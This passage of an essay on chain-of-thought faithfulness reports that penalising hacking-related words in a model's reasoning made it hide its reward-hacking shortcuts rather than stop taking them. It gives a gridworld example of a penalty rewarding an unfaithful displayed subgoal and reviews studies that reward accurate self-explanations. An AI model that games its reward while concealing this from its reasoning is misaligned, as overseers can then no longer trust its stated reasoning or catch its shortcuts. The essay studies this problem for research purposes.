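Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

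If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, though the run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

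The seven-square room shows why a penalty on a readout can have this effect. Suppose the door's lock is faulty, so the door opens without the key. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the door earns the agent its reward on the third step, worth 0.81, while fetching the key first is worth 0.43. A designer who wants the agent to fetch the key subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the screen shows DOOR before the agent has the key.

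| What the agent does | What the screen shows at the start | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the door | DOOR | 0.31 |
| Fetches the key first | KEY | 0.43 |
| Goes straight to the door | KEY | 0.81 |

The penalty makes the honest shortcut earn less than fetching the key, but an agent that shows KEY and goes to the door earns the most. It can do this if the worker ignores its subgoal or has learned to go to the door when the subgoal is KEY. The penalty therefore rewards the faults that make a displayed subgoal unfaithful.

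Some models may be better than others at keeping things out of their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark didn't yet exist.

### Rewarding an accurate account

The Google result is a strong argument against penalising reasoning for its content, but a weaker one against all training on explanations, because a reward can instead depend on whether the explanation is true. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of reward on two eight-billion-parameter language models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

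Researchers inserted a word or phrase into a question and compared the model's answers with and without it. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should then mention the added word, because it changed the answer. The model earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned a word that had changed its answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

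Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between changing the answer and appearing in the explanation. Suppose that added words change the answer to 40 questions out of 100, and that the model mentions the word in 32 of those and in 8 of the other 60. The correlation is

(32 × 52 − 8 × 8) / √(40 × 60 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.67

A model that mentioned every added word, or none, would score 0. After training, the correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and it reached 0.691 on a set of questions outside the training data. Cheah and colleagues also report that they checked for gaming of the reward, such as copying out the question, and ruled it out.

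Supervised training on examples was less successful. The models learned to predict which words would change their answers, with a correlation of over 0.66, but still struggled to mention those words when explaining an answer. An agent's network could likewise contain accurate information about what caused its decisions without that information ever appearing on the display.

*Why2Speak* reports a failed attempt to reward faithfulness. The model earned a bonus for correct decisions that changed when the researchers cut its reasoning short. As the filler test showed, such changes often come from disturbing the format, so the model could earn the bonus without relying on the content of its reasoning. The content effect was 12.6 points for the original model. It was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs with the bonus, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs that rewarded only correct decisions.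 The bonus may have made the results vary less between runs, but no run exceeded the original model's content effect.

Cheah and colleagues probably did better because their reward compared the explanation with a measured effect on the answer. Even so, training on one kind of insertion didn't carry over well to the other. The insertions were either random words or phrases that hinted at the user's opinion. After training on random words, only one of the two models became somewhat better at reporting the influence of opinions. Training on opinions didn't help either model report the influence of random words. The models may have learned to report particular kinds of insertion more than to report influences in general.

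The explanations in this method also come after the answer, so they can be accurate without affecting it. A driving planner that writes its manoeuvre first would need a different reward, perhaps one based on whether the path changes to match when the manoeuvre is replaced. It would also need some reward for driving well, because under the reward that Cheah and colleagues used, a planner that never reacted to an added cyclist and never mentioned one would always get the maximum score.
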